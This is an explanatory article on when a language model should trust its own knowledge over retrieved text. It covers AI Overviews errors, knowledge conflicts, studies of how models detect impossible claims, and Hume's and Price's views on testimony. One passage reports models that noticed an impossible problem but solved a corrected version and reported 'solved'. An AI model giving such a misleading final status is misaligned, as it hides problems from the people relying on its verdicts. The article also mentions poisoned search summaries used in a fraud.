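# When a language model should trust its own knowledge of what is physically possible over a retrieved text

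## What happens when a retrieved text contradicts what a model already knows?

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large amount of writing, to continue a text one small piece at a time, which lets it answer questions. Many products built on language models first run a search or look something up in a database, then put what they find in the model's input with the user's question. A document or passage supplied this way is called a retrieved text. Some retrieved texts are false, and a model may repeat them even when it learned the correct information in training.

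The best-known case dates from May 2024, when Google gave all its users in the United States AI Overviews, which are summaries that a language model writes from search results. The BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks* reported that some people who asked how to make cheese stick to pizza got advice to use "non-toxic glue", and that others read that geologists recommend eating one rock per day.

Reporters soon found where the answers came from. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* traced the glue advice to an eleven-year-old Reddit comment that was plainly a joke. The Daily Dot's *Google's news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* quotes the commenter's promise that the glue would "add a little unique flavor" and his preference for a brand of school glue. The advice to eat rocks came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper, but reached Google through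 the website of ResFrac, a real company that makes geological software. ResFrac had reposted the article because its photograph showed one of the company's advisers. In the repost, *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021), a Berkeley scientist suggests hiding loose rocks in peanut butter or ice cream.

Google first called the answers "isolated examples", then replied more fully at the end of the month in a blog post, *AI Overviews*. The company wrote that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and hardly any serious page discussed the question. The satire therefore filled what search engineers call a data void. Google also said that the Overviews do not usually make things up, because it built them to show only what top web results support. It listed several repairs, including better detection of nonsensical queries and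 limits on satire and forum posts. All the listed repairs change which questions get an Overview or which pages feed it, but not how the model weighs a page against what it has already learned.

Filtering pages is also hard to finish. Roytburg (2024) reports in *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* that the glue answer returned in June 2024, this time citing a news article about the original mistake, though Fortune's reporters could no longer get an Overview for such searches.

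The Overviews have improved since. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a test of 4,326 searches that the start-up Oumi ran for the New York Times. In October 2025, 85 percent of the answers were correct, and in February 2026, 91 percent were. Google objected that the benchmark contains errors and does not resemble real searches. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, instead checked whether 98,020 claims matched the pages that the Overviews cited for them, and found 11.0 percent unsupported. This check is useful for a product with more than two billion users, but the glue advice would have passed it, since the cited page did recommend glue.

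### Background knowledge and the cutoff

During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model predicts the next piece of a text, compares its prediction with the real continuation, and adjusts its parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, to improve later predictions. It learns facts that many texts repeat, such as the freezing point of water, and can then state them without being given a document. Research papers call this background knowledge parametric knowledge, or the model's prior. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as publicly available information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. After pretraining, further training turns the model into a usable assistant.

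A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Because developers stop collecting text before they release a model, it is out of date on the day it appears. Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5*, for example, gives a January 2026 cutoff for a model released on 9 June that year. Developers could in principle keep training a released model on fresh news, but *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why they rarely do: retraining a large model is impractical, and new data can damage what the model learned earlier, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

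A model's training cutoff is also less clear than a single date suggests. Pęzik and colleagues asked a range of models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events and looked for the date after which the answers suddenly got worse. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, that date was September 2023, but OpenAI had declared a cutoff of July 2024, and the model gave September 2021 when asked. Part of the explanation is how developers assemble training data. *Dated Data* (2024) traces such gaps to web collections that contain much older material than their dates imply, and to imperfect removal of duplicate pages. A model therefore cannot settle a disagreement with a retrieved text simply by checking whether an event falls after its cutoff, because it may be wrong about the cutoff by years.

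A model can also give an outdated answer without any sign of uncertainty. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. Its answer relied on outdated American standards and contained no sign of uncertainty, although that level had become the European Union's limit in February 2024.

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component finds passages that match the question and the system adds them to the model's input. The model can then draw on both the passages and its background knowledge to write an answer. Retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters, so the old knowledge remains alongside the new text. For this reason, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, regard conflict between the two as inevitable.

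### What counts as a knowledge conflict

A knowledge conflict occurs when the retrieved text and the model's background knowledge give different answers to the same question. The survey by Xu and colleagues calls this a context-memory conflict and uses "knowledge conflict" more broadly. The broader term also covers contradictions among the supplied documents and inconsistencies within the model's own knowledge, which show up when the model answers a reworded question differently. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses the same three categories.

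A knowledge conflict needs only one retrieved page that contradicts what the model already knows. It is easy to confuse with disagreement between documents, since both can arise in a single search. The Decoder reports that the Overview, asked what year the Bob Marley Museum opened, answered 1987 instead of 1986 after drawing on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page that disagreed. A model that knew nothing about the museum's opening would face the same difficulty, and could only compare the three pages. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026), a study of seven models, found a consistent bias in such comparisons towards whichever evidence came earlier in the input.

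A retrieved text can be false without contradicting anything the model knows. In *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, Dupré (2026) reported an FBI case against an Oregon man who allegedly used false AI Overviews to help pass himself off as a professional football player. He and a partner are said to have taken $1.3 million from dozens of women. A model has probably learned nothing about such an obscure person, so it would have no background knowledge to help it reject the false claim.

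Xu and colleagues name two main causes of conflict between a retrieved text and a model's knowledge. The world may have changed since the model was trained, or someone may have put misinformation into the documents, deliberately or not. The model should follow the text if its own knowledge is out of date, but not if the text is false. But in both cases the model receives a passage that disagrees with what it learned, so the disagreement alone doesn't show which one is right.

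### Two ways to be wrong

The text is either true or false, and the model either follows it or overrules it. (It can also report both answers or decline to choose, but the basic errors are easier to see without those options.) This gives four outcomes:

| | The model follows the text | The model overrules the text |
|---|---|---|
| **The text is true** | Correct answer | Dogmatism |
| **The text is false** | Credulity | Correct answer |

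A model can err by adopting a false retrieved claim (credulity), as with the glue and the rocks, or by rejecting a true one (dogmatism). Dogmatism rarely makes the news, perhaps because an outdated answer looks ordinary. It can also be hard to identify from outside the model. In the Oumi test, an Overview found the website that lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member of the Classical Music Hall of Fame but still denied any record of his induction. The model may have rejected the page's claim or only misread it.

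A test that looks for one of these errors and not the other is easy to pass for the wrong reason. Suppose that twenty retrieved texts all contradict a model's background knowledge. Ten are true and ten are false, and six imaginary models read them:

| Model | True texts accepted | False texts accepted | Score on the false texts | Score on the true texts | Score on all twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
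| Ignores every text | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Believes every text | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Tosses a coin | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Balanced | 8 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Wary | 6 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Trusting | 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 16 |

On the ten false texts alone, the model that ignores everything would get full marks and be indistinguishable from the wary model, which does read what it receives. The model that believes everything would get a perfect score if the test used only the ten true texts. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) includes both true and false texts for this reason.

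The table also separates two qualities that a single score combines. Discrimination is how well a model tells true texts from false ones. It can be measured simply as the share of true texts accepted minus the share of false texts accepted. The first three models score zero because whether they accept a text has nothing to do with whether it is true. The last three score 60 percentage points each (80 minus 20, 60 minus 0, 100 minus 40). Bias is how readily a model accepts texts in general. The wary model accepts 30 percent of all the texts, the balanced one 50 percent and the trusting one 70 percent.

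The distinction matters when someone tries to improve a model. Suppose a developer instructs the wary model to rely on the supplied documents, and it then behaves like the trusting one. It would make four credulous errors instead of its four dogmatic ones. Its score on a test made only of true texts would rise sharply, even though it had become no better at telling true from false.

The right amount of bias depends on what the model will read. With the same acceptance rates and 100 texts, 95 of them true, the wary model makes 38 errors, the balanced model 20 and the trusting model 2. A model that believes everything makes only 5, fewer than the balanced model, although the balanced model is far better at telling true texts from false ones. If 95 of the 100 texts are false, the wary model makes 2 errors and the trusting model 38. These counts treat every error as equally bad, but errors usually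 differ in how much harm they do. Accepting a recipe with glue in it, for example, does more harm than accepting a museum's opening year that is off by one.

### Two example documents

Neither of the 2024 answers described anything physically impossible, since a person can swallow a pebble and glue will mix into tomato sauce. Ordinary knowledge about food should have stopped them. Two other documents illustrate the harder distinction between a text that cannot be true and one that is only surprising.

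The first, the water text, is an invented passage in the style of a school textbook. It states that pure water freezes at 100 degrees Celsius at normal atmospheric pressure. Every model has learned that water freezes at 0 degrees and boils at about 100. The passage has to specify the pressure because ice can exist at 100 degrees, but only at more than twenty thousand times atmospheric pressure. The text is false, and a model that adopted its claim would be credulous.

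The second, the shooting report, is a news story about an event that Pęzik and colleagues use in one of their questions. Early on 4 December 2024, a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, outside a hotel in New York City. A model whose training data end in the summer of 2024 would still name Thompson as chief executive and would have had no reason to expect his murder. The report is true, so rejecting it would be dogmatic. A model that always follows retrieved texts gets the shooting right and the water wrong, and one that always keeps to its background knowledge does the reverse.

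## What does "physically impossible" mean, and can a model tell it from "very unlikely"?

In everyday speech, people use "impossible" for events that would break a law of nature, like the one in the water text, and for events that are merely unexpected, like the one in the shooting report. They also use it for contradictions and for feats that no current machine can manage. A model deciding whether to overrule a text has to separate these cases, because its background knowledge is much more reliable about some than about others.

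### Four kinds of "impossible"

Some claims contradict themselves or a mathematical theorem, so they are false whatever the laws of physics are. They can still look like hard problems that have a solution. One example is the claim that six identical convex polygons can form a Venn diagram that looks the same after a one-sixth turn. A Venn diagram has exactly one region for every combination of its shapes, so 15 regions would lie inside exactly two of the six polygons. The symmetry would divide those regions into sets of six, which is impossible because 15 is not divisible by six. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of models that grade university mathematics, includes a problem of this kind. One answer to it was a vague argument that small shifts of the polygons would produce the diagram. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview's assessment correctly stated that no such diagram exists but still gave the answer half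 marks, while other models gave it 0.9 out of 1.

A claim can break a law of nature without contradicting itself. We can describe a world in which particles travel faster than light, for example, even though this is impossible in ours according to relativity. Physicists know the laws only through evidence, so the hard cases are measurements that seem to break one. In 2011 a team reported that neutrinos, which are very light particles, had travelled faster than light. The team later traced the result to faults in its equipment, including a badly connected cable. Before then, as *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) recounts, theorists had proposed several plausible explanations for the apparent effect. Being able to think of a mechanism is therefore weak evidence that a claim is physically possible.

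Other claims are technically infeasible, meaning that no physical law forbids them but present equipment can't achieve them. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *PhysDox*, collected plans for experiments with body sensors, some of them unworkable. One example is a claim to measure blood pressure to within 0.01 millimetres of mercury without a cuff or calibration. Today's devices fall far short of that, but a better device could make it feasible. *PhysDox* puts this claim in the same category as a radar placed behind an aluminium plate, which can never work because the metal blocks the waves.

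Finally, some things have merely never happened. In 2023 researchers announced that a material called LK-99 conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure. No known law forbids such a material, and *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* uses LK-99 as an example of a result that is surprising but not impossible. The announcement was wrong, so a reader would have been right to doubt it even though no known law ruled it out.

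A model's knowledge cutoff matters most for claims about what machines can do and what has happened before, because someone may have built a new device or broken a record since the training data ended. It matters less for physical facts that don't change, such as the freezing point of water.

### Missing conditions and hidden violations

Many statements that sound like laws hold only under conditions that people often leave out, which is why the water text specifies the pressure. For example, "Water boils at 70°C" is roughly right at the summit of Everest, though badly wrong at sea level. Very pure water can also stay liquid well below 0°C if ice crystals have nothing to form on. A reader who assumes normal conditions may dogmatically reject a true report about unusual ones.

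A text can also break a physical law even when every sentence in it looks normal. Suppose it says that a 2-kilowatt kettle brings a litre of water from 20°C to the boil in one minute. Heating a litre of water by one degree takes about 4,190 joules, so heating it by 80 degrees takes about 335,000. The kettle takes in only 120,000 joules in a minute. The water would have to gain nearly three times that much energy, which violates the conservation of energy. A model may know the law and the heat capacity of water and still miss the error unless it does the calculation.

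Liu and colleagues give an example of a language model making such a mistake itself. To save power, it recommended taking 500 readings per second from a muscle sensor. The signal contained frequencies of up to 500 cycles per second, and capturing those takes more than 1,000 readings per second. At the lower rate, the fast parts of the signal show up as false slow ones, and no later processing can repair the recording.

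### What the probability of a sentence reveals

The early tests of whether models draw these lines did not ask them anything. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so researchers can calculate how probable it finds a whole sentence by adding up logarithms:

log P(sentence) = Σ log P(token | all earlier tokens)

They then compare two sentences that differ in a word or in word order. The model scores a point if it gives the possible sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 percent.

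*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) compared sentences such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". The five models it tested scored the possible event higher in 93 to 98 percent of pairs, and human ratings did so in every pair. When the choice was between a likely and an unlikely event, such as a nanny tutoring a boy and a boy tutoring a nanny, the models scored the likely one higher in 74 to 84 percent of pairs, and people did so in 95 percent. The models' better results on impossible events don't show that they recognised impossibility, because each impossible sentence was paired with a very ordinary one, and a model that simply scored ordinary events higher would have done just as well.

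Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, separated three properties that usually go together: whether an event is possible, whether it is typical, and whether the last word is related to the rest of the sentence. One of their sentences begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the". "Doctor" makes it possible and typical, and is related to the topic. "Patient" is possible and related but not typical, and "guest" is possible but neither typical nor related. "Medication" and "stamp" are both impossible, since neither can discover anything, but "medication" fits the topic. Each comparison in English used 154 pairs of this sort:

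| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Pairs in which models preferred the possible ending (lowest to highest model) |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 95.5–100% |
| doctor | medication | 85.8–98.1% |
| patient | stamp | 87.1–98.7% |
| patient | medication | 69.0–79.4% |
| guest | stamp | 68.4–84.5% |
| guest | medication | 16.8–42.6% |

Every model did worse than guessing on the pairs in the last row, where a model could assign a higher probability to "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" than to "by the explorer". Results in Mandarin were similar, with scores from 22.4 to 50.0 percent. Larger models did no better. Google's Gemma 2 9B had the lowest English score, while the older and slightly smaller Gemma 7B scored 41.3 percent. Michaelov and colleagues also tracked ten sizes of another model, Pythia, through training, and none learned to do better than chance on this comparison.

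The models had only been pretrained, and the only kind of impossibility tested was a lifeless thing doing what only a living thing can do. The result is still relevant to retrieved texts. The water text resembles the "medication" example because water, degrees and the number 100 often occur together, so the false sentence is probably not very surprising word by word. The shooting report is more like the "guest" example because it is true, but a model would have given its combination of words a low probability.

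Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, got a more favourable result from sentence probability. They wrote 70 beginnings, each with an ending for four categories, the last of which they call inconceivable because the description makes no sense in any world. In one experiment 149 people sorted the descriptions into the categories, and in another 50 people rated on a scale from 0 to 100 how likely each event was:

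| Category | Example | People who chose the researchers' category | Mean likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | chilling a drink using ice | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | chilling a drink using snow | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | chilling a drink using fire | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | chilling a drink using yesterday | 83% | 4.2 |

People could tell the impossible from the inconceivable even though they rated both as almost equally unlikely, which suggests that they weren't judging the category by probability alone. They also disagreed with the researchers quite often, calling the impossible items improbable in 12 percent of cases. Sometimes they did so with some justification, since the gas refrigerators in many caravans do chill drinks using fire.

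Hu and colleagues measured each model's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to an ending given its beginning. In all five neural models, from the small GPT-2 to Llama 3 70B, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable. A simpler program that only counted word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text could not separate the four categories, so the neural models had learned more than which words occur together. In another model, whose training the researchers could follow, the gap between improbable and impossible appeared later than the gaps between other categories. Young children similarly tend to call improbable events impossible.

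The two results are compatible. Michaelov and colleagues deliberately set relatedness against possibility, whereas Hu and colleagues compared averages over many descriptions without doing so. A model reading a document has to judge one claim at a time, and the average surprisal of impossible claims helps little with that because a claim can have a low probability for many reasons. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, found that eight models assigned even higher surprisal to sentences with odd meanings than to ungrammatical ones, and about as much to socially or contextually odd sentences.

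### What the model's internal activity reveals

A model may contain information that is hard to see in its word probabilities. As the model processes text, each of its layers (the successive stages of the calculation) produces a list of numbers for every token. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and test whether possible and impossible sentences tend to lie in different directions.

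Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, computed such directions from the *Shades of Zero* descriptions. To separate improbable from impossible, for example, they took pairs such as "Someone baked a cake inside an airfryer" and "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer". They fed the model each sentence separately and recorded the list of numbers at the final full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence. Then they subtracted one list from the other and averaged the differences over all *n* pairs:

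v = (1/n) Σ (r_improbable − r_impossible)

Here r is the list recorded for one sentence. Averaging tends to cancel what is specific to cakes or drinks, leaving the direction v that the pairs share. To classify two new sentences, the researchers multiplied each sentence's list by v, number by number, and added up the products. They classified the sentence with the larger total as the improbable one. They chose the layer that worked best on pairs they had held back.

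In models with at least two billion parameters, these directions classified sentences from three other collections at least as well as probability did. They also worked on the pairs where probability had failed in the study by Michaelov and colleagues. Results were mixed in smaller models.

That success is limited. Lepori and colleagues class a microscope that funds research, or a medication that discovers a cure, as inconceivable, and models first learn to separate the inconceivable from everything else. The distinction between improbable and impossible, which matters most for a retrieved text, appeared last as models got larger and trained for longer. None of the deliberately misleading pairs included a fluent sentence that broke a law of physics.

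The directions also matched human opinion far better than probability did. Lepori and colleagues used each of them to estimate what share of people would call an event possible, with these results for Gemma 2 9B:

| "Someone is about to ..." | People who said possible | Estimate from the directions | Estimate from probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
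| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The probability estimates hardly change between five hours and five years, but the estimates from the directions fall steeply. The comparison is with participants' opinions, which can be wrong. Nearly half of them thought staying awake for five days was impossible, though a Californian student stayed awake for about eleven days in the 1960s.

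There is some evidence that models use these directions when they write. When Lepori and colleagues added the impossibility direction to Gemma 2 2B's internal activity, the model's continuations of "Someone fixed the car with a" changed from tools such as a hammer and a screwdriver to a broken mirror or a 3D printer. They call this evidence preliminary.

The two methods disagree because the probability of a sentence reflects everything that helps to predict words, including topic, grammar and how common each word is, while a direction computed from matched pairs filters much of that out. A model that used low probability to detect false claims in documents would therefore flag true but unexpected news, and it might miss fluent falsehoods. The internal evidence is more encouraging, because it suggests that a model that repeats an impossible claim may still have the information needed to doubt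 it.

Using that information to flag impossible claims would take more than these experiments provide. They compare two short sentences at a time, but a retrieved document supplies one claim with nothing to compare it to. Someone would have to choose the point on the scale at which a claim counts as impossible. The more readily the model flags claims, the more dogmatic and less credulous it will be.

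A direction can also capture more than the property it is named for. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) used the same averaging method and found that the direction for valid arguments overlaps with the one for plausible statements. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports that a model does represent falsehood and impossibility differently. The paper adds that "possibility" for a language model may mean only compatibility with constraints it has learned from language, and leaves open whether the internal signal affects the model's judgements.

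### Tests on models from 2026

The models in these experiments are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and unlike models in newer studies, they were not asked for a verdict. Verdicts in words need careful reading because *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models attach higher probabilities than people do to "unlikely" and "improbable". When a model answers "unlikely", readers may therefore assume a lower probability than the model attaches to the word.

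Liu and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 683 experimental plans that experts had labelled valid, slightly flawed or fatally flawed. The best result was 53.0 on a 100-point score that gives the three labels equal weight. A crude keyword search scored 43.0, and always answering "fatally flawed" scored 23.7. The best-scoring set-up missed a fifth of the fatal flaws, usually by calling them minor. It never mentioned the problem in 41 of the 76 misses and played it down in the other 35. Compared with experts, the models did much worse when the plan only implied the violated constraint.

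On average, the models also objected to 21 percent of the valid plans. Giving them an automatic report on the plan's hardware and physics reduced these false alarms from 23 to 14 percent, but the share of fatal flaws they caught also fell, from about 59 to about 54 percent averaged over the six models. Some of the apparent improvement therefore came from the models accepting plans more readily. The scores also depend on where experts draw the line between minor and fatal flaws. One plan classed as fatally flawed puts a catheter into the arteries of healthy volunteers, which is medically unacceptable but physically possible.

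*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) has a cleaner test of physical impossibility. It uses 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair is solvable, and the other changes a single value or premise to make the situation impossible. Two independent calculations confirmed each impossibility. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but not pull it down. The impossible version includes a gauge reading that the beam's left end moved down by 2.84 millimetres, but the other figures imply that it lifts by 3.49 millimetres. The models had to end each answer with "solved" or "cannot solve", and had no warning that anything might be wrong.

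Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems. Opus 4.8 rejected 7, Sonnet 5 rejected 3 and Haiku 4.5 rejected 2. Skill at solving problems does not fully explain these differences. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, Opus 4.8 solved 19 and GPT-5.5 only 16, yet GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the impossible ones. Nearly all the models rarely rejected a valid problem, so the high scores reflect an ability to tell impossible problems from valid ones. The best current models can evidently detect a violation that shows up only in a calculation, at least when they have to do that calculation anyway, which they don't when summarising a retrieved page for a user.

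Detecting the violation did not always lead to the right verdict. Three other recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, together misclassified 12 impossible problems. All 12 answers pointed out the flaw, but in 11 of them the model then solved a corrected version and reported "solved". Software that reads only the final status would miss the objection that an engineer would see in the full answer.

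The results were also unstable. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the impossible problems in three runs, but only 12 in a fourth run about a day later with the same prompts. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the model behind the service had changed or the answers vary that much. They then replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" in the prompt and asked for the type of defect and a reason. With these changes, Opus 5 rejected all 30 impossible problems and solved all 30 valid ones. Sonnet 5.5 also rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 27, but solved only 25 valid ones, down from 29.

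## How improbable must a report be before its reader should reject it?

The best current models can recognise many claims that break a physical law. Most of the surprising claims in retrieved texts are only improbable, though, and people rightly believe improbable reports every day. Philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century about when a report is too improbable to believe. One of their first examples is in John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), where a Dutch ambassador tells the King of Siam that water in Holland sometimes gets hard enough in cold weather to bear an elephant. The king replies that he believed the ambassador's earlier strange stories because he thought him a sober and fair man, but is now sure the ambassador is lying.

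Locke thought that belief in a report should depend on how well it fits the hearer's own experience, how many witnesses there are, how honest and skilled they are, and whether others contradict them. The king had a good witness, but the claim went against everything he had seen. The report was true, so his answer was dogmatic, but it is not obvious what he did wrong.

### Hume's argument

David Hume, in *Of Miracles* (1748), gave the best-known argument for siding with experience. It has four premises:

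1. Experience is our only guide to matters of fact, and a wise person proportions belief to the evidence.
2. Our trust in testimony also comes from experience. We have found that reports usually match the facts, and that some kinds of witness are more reliable than others.
3. The more unusual the reported event, the more our experience counts against it and the less the testimony is worth.
4. A miracle violates a law of nature. Uniform experience supports such laws, so the evidence against a miracle is as strong as evidence from experience can be.

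Hume concluded that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event. Someone who hears that a dead man came back to life should ask which is less likely, that it happened or that the witness is lying or mistaken, and should "always reject the greater miracle".

This is a standard for testimony, and the second half of Hume's essay argues that no report of a miracle has ever met it. He complains that too few of the witnesses were educated, that people love wonder and that religion gives them motives to deceive. A review of Robert Fogelin's *A Defense of Hume on Miracles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accepts this reading but doubts that the standard leaves any room for accepting a miracle. If perfect testimony contradicted a law of nature, the reviewer thinks, Hume could only suspend judgement until someone found a flaw in the testimony,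 revised the law or showed that the event fitted it after all.

Hume's version of Locke's king is an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume wrote that the prince "reasoned justly", because the reports described conditions he had never met and so required very strong testimony. In a later note Hume added that frost was extraordinary for the prince but not miraculous. The people of Sumatra had always seen liquid water in their own climate, but they had never seen water in a Russian winter, so they could not be sure what it would do there.

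In *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), John Earman finds this defence inadequate. Every inference from experience goes beyond the conditions already observed, so Hume needs to explain why the step from warm water to cold water is worse than any other. Hume also cannot appeal to the experience of mankind as a whole, because if humans first lived in hot parts of Africa, there was a time when nobody had seen ice. Earman adds that the prince probably had relevant experience, since he would have known that molten metal hardens and steam turns to water as they cool, and this should have made him somewhat less sure that water could never harden.

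### Price's reply

Richard Price, a minister and mathematician, prepared Thomas Bayes's essay on probability for publication after Bayes's death. *Richard Price, the First Bayesian* (Stigler, 2018) shows that he did so partly to refute Hume. Price attacked Hume openly in 1767.

Price pointed out that newspapers mostly report uncommon things. Suppose a newspaper is right two times out of three and carries nine reports of events such as a birth of triplets or a death by lightning. Each event is more unusual than a mistake in the newspaper, so Hume's rule seems to require rejecting all nine reports, although about six are true. The problem is worse for a lottery, where any particular result is extremely improbable before the draw, but we believe even an ordinary report of it. Price concluded that an event's improbability does not in itself make testimony about it less reliable. He argued that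 if a witness has no wish to deceive and is wrong one time in ten, each report is 90 percent likely to be true, however improbable the event was.

In *Weighing Up Hume's "Of Miracles"*, Peter Millican (2024) describes a lottery with 1,000 tickets, where a careless clerk causes the local paper to print the wrong winning number 1 percent of the time. The holder of ticket 718 reads that 718 has won. The holder should be 99 percent confident of having won, because 99 percent of the numbers the paper prints are correct. But by Hume's maxim the holder should not believe the report, because 718 had only a 0.1 percent chance of winning and the paper was ten times more likely to make a mistake.

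Price's principle fails just as badly for a medical test that Millican (2013) describes in an earlier defence of Hume, *Earman on Hume on Miracles*. The test is for a genetic condition that affects one person in a million, and it gives the right answer 99.9 percent of the time, whether or not the person has the condition. If a billion people took it, about 999 people with the condition and 999,999 without it would test positive, so only one positive result in 1,002 would be correct. Hume's maxim is right here, because a mistake by the test is far more probable than the condition. Most people ignore how rare the condition is and trust the test, an error that psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. Millican credits Hume with anticipating its discovery by more than two centuries.

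### Bayes' rule

A good rule must accept the lottery result and doubt the medical one. Bayes' rule, which later mathematicians developed from Bayes's essay, does both. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false:

odds after the report = odds before the report × P(report if the claim is true) / P(report if the claim is false)

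The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more readily a source would make this report if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose that a source makes the report with probability 0.99 if the claim is true and 0.001 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.001, or 990, so one report multiplies the odds by 990:

| Odds before | What the reader receives | Odds after | Probability that the claim is true |
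|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000,000 | One report | 990 to 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | Two independent reports | 980,100 to 1,000,000 | 49.5% |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | One report and a copy of it | 990 to 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 to 100 | One report | 990 to 100 | 91% |

The same report from the same source can therefore deserve almost no belief or a great deal, depending on how plausible the claim was beforehand, which is the sound part of Hume's third premise.

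Price's lottery gives a different result because the denominator of the likelihood ratio is the probability of this particular false report. When 718 has not won, the paper prints 718 only if the clerk makes a mistake and happens to pick that number out of 999 wrong ones. The chance of that is 1 percent divided by 999, or about 1 in 100,000. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 99,000, which turns odds of 1 to 999 into odds of 99 to 1. For the medical test, the whole error rate goes into the denominator because the test can be wrong about a healthy person in only one way, by coming out positive.

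Earman makes the same comparison with a single witness who is wrong one time in ten, and it shows that Price was right about the lottery but wrong to generalise from it. If the witness reads out the number of a lottery ticket, and any mistake is equally likely to produce any of the wrong numbers, the report is 90 percent likely to be true however many tickets there are. If the witness instead reports drawing the one white ball from an urn of 1,000, the other 999 being black, the report has only a 1 in 112 chance of being true.

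He saw one important exception. People readily believe a report that ticket 1,500 came out first in a lottery, he observed, but hesitate if the report names ticket 1, although the two are equally likely to be drawn. Their hesitation is reasonable, because someone inventing a result might well choose 1. They should also hesitate if the reporter knows that somebody has bet on the number. In Millican's lottery, suppose that the clerk is a friend of the person holding ticket 718 and that every wrong report names that ticket. The paper is still wrong only 1 percent of the time, but the likelihood ratio falls from about 99,000 to 99, and the holder's chance of having won, given the report, falls from 99 percent to 9 percent.

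Earman dismisses Hume's maxim as a truism, taking it to mean that we should believe a miracle only if the testimony makes it more likely than not. Millican replies that Hume was comparing how often testimony of that kind is false with how improbable the event was beforehand, which a reader can estimate separately. This comparison is useful in the medical test but fails for lotteries. Millican therefore revises the maxim to say that testimony makes an improbable event more likely than not only if a false report of that very event would be less probable than the event itself. This version gives the right answer in all these cases, but the reader must consider how each false report might arise.

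Some invented figures show how this works for the shooting report. Suppose the chance of a gunman killing the executive Brian Thompson on a given day is 1 in 100 million. Suppose also that a careful newspaper mistakenly reports the murder of a prominent person on one day in 100,000, and that the false report is equally likely to be about any of 10,000 people. The chance of a false report about Thompson on that day is then 1 in a billion. The murder is ten times as probable as the false report, so a single article makes it about 91 percent likely.

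Mistakes about the freezing point of water don't spread over thousands of possibilities in this way. People associate water with the numbers 0 and 100, so a writer who confuses freezing with boiling will produce exactly the claim in the water text, as will anyone who wants a simple falsehood for testing a model. The claim is far less likely than the murder to begin with, and the report raises its odds much less.

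How a page was found also affects how much evidence it provides. Suppose that 10,000 web pages touch on a question and that each has a 0.001 chance of containing a certain false claim. About ten pages will contain it. A search for the pages that best match an odd question may well return one of the ten, and finding such a page is then almost no evidence that the claim is true, even though the average page is very reliable. The denominator should therefore be the chance that the search would return such a page if the claim were false. That chance was high in the data void that the satire about eating rocks filled.

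### Several sources

Each independent report multiplies the odds that an event happened, so enough witnesses can in principle establish anything that has some chance of being true. Charles Babbage, the designer of early computing machines, used this argument against Hume in 1838. Earman shows that the witnesses only have to be more likely to report the event if it happened than if it did not, and need not be right more often than they are wrong. Twenty independent witnesses, each twice as likely to report the event if it happened, multiply the odds by more than a million.

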